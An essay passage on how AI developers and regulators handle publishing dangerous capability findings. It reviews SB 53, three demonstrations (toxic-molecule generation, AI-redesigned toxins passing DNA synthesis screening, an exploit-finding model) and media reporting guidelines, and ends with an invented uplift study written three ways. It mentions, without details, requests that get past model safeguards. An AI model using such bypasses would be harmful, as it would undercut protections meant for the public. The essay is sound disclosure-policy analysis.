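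"Public safety" in SB 53 is broad enough to cover the name of a neglected method of attack. The European wording clearly covers instructions for getting past a safeguard, but it might not cover a bare idea. Neither set of rules sets a date for reconsidering a redaction, though *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends setting one at the outset. Without a date, a company has little reason to publish details that are no longer dangerous.

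SB 53 could in principle also discourage scaremongering. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The wording applies equally to companies that exaggerate a danger to make their products sound powerful, although the obvious targets are companies that play one down.

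### Three demonstrations

Of these publications, a capability demonstration gives the strongest encouragement, because it proves that something is possible. If the researchers release a working tool, they also provide uplift. The closest evidence on tools is the early spread of DeepNude and ARTEX, which required little skill to use. None of the three demonstrations below came with a tool like that.

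A Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Urbina and colleagues, who worked for a small drug-discovery company, to consider how someone could misuse their work. In less than six hours, their software generated 40,000 candidate molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. In 2022 they published a paper disclosing that this was possible and outlining their approach, but they didn't list the new molecules. Nobody made any of them, so the experiment didn't show that the predictions were right or that an attacker could produce the substances.

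The paper got a lot of attention and became a standard example in writing about AI risk. Nobody has publicly linked it to an attack, but this doesn't show that publication was safe, because chemical attacks are rare and the practical work they require is difficult. The benefit of publishing it is just as hard to measure. The team proposed ethics training, controlled access to models and a hotline for reporting misuse, but it could not release a fix with the paper because there was no specific weakness to repair.

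In the second demonstration, The Tech (2025) reports, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI in 2023 to redesign a known toxin. They sent the altered sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all of them passed the companies' screening. They took a paper about this to a workshop, where Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it.

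They didn't publish until October 2025, after a wider team had worked with the companies to improve the screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the weakness and the repair together. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* reproduces a summary from *Science* saying that the patches greatly improved detection. The researchers kept the most sensitive data and code out of the paper. Scientists who want this material have to apply to an independent biosecurity organisation, which considers who they are and why they need it.

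An attacker who reads the paper learns that AI can disguise a dangerous protein, but also that at least some companies now check orders for such disguises. The attacker may still respond by ordering from a company that hasn't updated its software. This is a smaller problem than it would have been in 2023, when almost nothing would have stopped the order.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 was on a much larger scale. The company withheld the model from general release. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Project Glasswing initially gave large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to the model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it later added about 150 more in over 15 countries.

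Anthropic also withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws the model had found, because nobody had patched them yet. But it published a lot about the model's abilities, including a 244-page report that was its first for a model it wasn't selling (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). Attackers couldn't use the model, but they learned that a model capable of such attacks existed. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, so it was offering defenders only a head start (quoted in Willison, 2026).

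Mosk's study of the large technology companies suggests that the defenders with the most staff benefited. Other defenders made little use of the head start. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them (12%). VulnCheck estimates that Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its findings, so secrecy also kept many maintainers from learning about weaknesses in their own code.

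Secrecy also made Anthropic's claims hard to check. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and objects that Anthropic is asking people to trust it. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that the company and six independent security firms assessed 1,752 of the model's more serious findings and confirmed over 90%. This is good evidence that the flaws are real, but it doesn't show that other models would have missed them. Anthropic also publishes details of each flaw after the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can gradually check more of its claims.

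In these three cases, withholding information helped most when someone used the delay to build a defence. A small group of companies managed to update their screening in two years, but seven months was too short for hundreds of volunteer projects. The 2022 team had no obvious fix to wait for.

### Lessons from media guidelines

Journalists have faced the same problem for much longer. Guidelines on reporting suicide discourage details of the method, dramatic headlines and simple explanations for a death. Guidelines on mass shootings mostly aim to avoid making attackers famous. Campaigns such as No Notoriety ask news organisations to limit the use of the attacker's name and picture, but not to stop covering the attack.

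The best-known evidence that such guidelines work comes from Austria. In 1987 suicide-prevention experts asked newspapers to change how they covered one type of suicide in Vienna, which the press had been reporting dramatically. Coverage changed, and within months suicides and attempts of that type fell by about 80%. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007) later estimated that the whole country had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines (confidence interval 13 to 149), or about 4% of the national total at the time.

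Other things changed in Austria in those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule them all out as causes. But the decline was clearest in regions where the press cooperated most, which supports the idea that the coverage made a difference. The national figure also suggests that people didn't simply switch to another method.

Researchers haven't shown that the guidelines on mass shootings prevent attacks, and showing this would be very difficult. Diouane and Silver's data contain about five public mass shootings a year in the United States. A 4% reduction, as in Austria, would prevent one attack every five years. News organisations have also adopted the guidelines at different times, and attackers' names spread on social media anyway.

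The Austrian result suggests that publishers can lower the risk by changing how they cover a subject, without having to stop covering it. We can't use it to estimate how much a rule for AI publications would achieve, because far more people are at risk of suicide than are considering a biological attack.

AI companies already follow the advice about methods when they redact technical steps, but they have no comparable practice for the advice about drama. A headline claiming that a model could let anyone kill millions would satisfy most redaction rules because it contains no technical information. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rule on public summaries specifically calls for discouraging facts, such as how many participants failed. The Frontier Model Forum does ask for participants' results and a study's limitations, but its stated aim is to help readers interpret the findings correctly, not to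 discourage attackers.

Suicide-reporting guidelines could also rely on a fairly small number of editors. A handful of AI companies produce most of the important test results. They can't control the headlines once they publish a report, but they can write the summary that most journalists will read.

### One finding written three ways

Suppose a company tests whether its new AI model helps novices with a difficult laboratory task that could be one step in making a weapon. The numbers here are invented. Four of the 50 people who have only the internet succeed (8%), compared with 12 of the 50 who also have the model with its safeguards turned off (24%). The testers also find a kind of request that gets past the safeguards in the version customers will use.

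The company's marketing team suggests this:

"Our latest model is so powerful that it can turn a complete beginner into a bioweapons expert."

The researchers prefer a full technical report that names the disease agent and the task, reproduces the conversations in which the model helped most, and includes the requests that got past the safeguards.

A third version reads:

"With our model, 24% of novices completed one laboratory task, compared with 8% without it. The true difference could plausibly be between 2 and 30 percentage points. About three-quarters of the people with the model still failed, and we did not test the other steps an attack would require. We found a weakness in our safeguards and fixed it before release. An independent institute has read the details we left out and agrees that they do not change these conclusions."

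| Version | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | An alarming claim that they can't check | Exaggerated confidence, but no technical help |
| Full report | Everything they need to repeat the test and repair similar models | A choice of agent, practical advice and a way past the safeguards |
| Third version | The size of the effect, its limits and some independent assurance | News that AI helps somewhat, and that most novices fail anyway |

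The marketing version contains the least information but could easily inspire more attempts than the third version. It would also be of little use to a legislator, who couldn't tell whether the model had raised the success rate by 16 percentage points or by 90. The full report is the most useful to other scientists, but most of them could get what they need through a restricted channel. An attacker would benefit most from the details that such a channel protects.

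The third version also has a drawback. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, and their safety teams wouldn't learn enough from that version to check. The company should therefore send them the details privately.

It also depends on the company having fixed the weakness. If the model is already in use and the repair will take a month, the company can delay that part of the report or say only that it has temporarily restricted some requests. But the company can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded to run themselves, so publishing the details after 12 months could be nearly as dangerous as publishing them on the first day.
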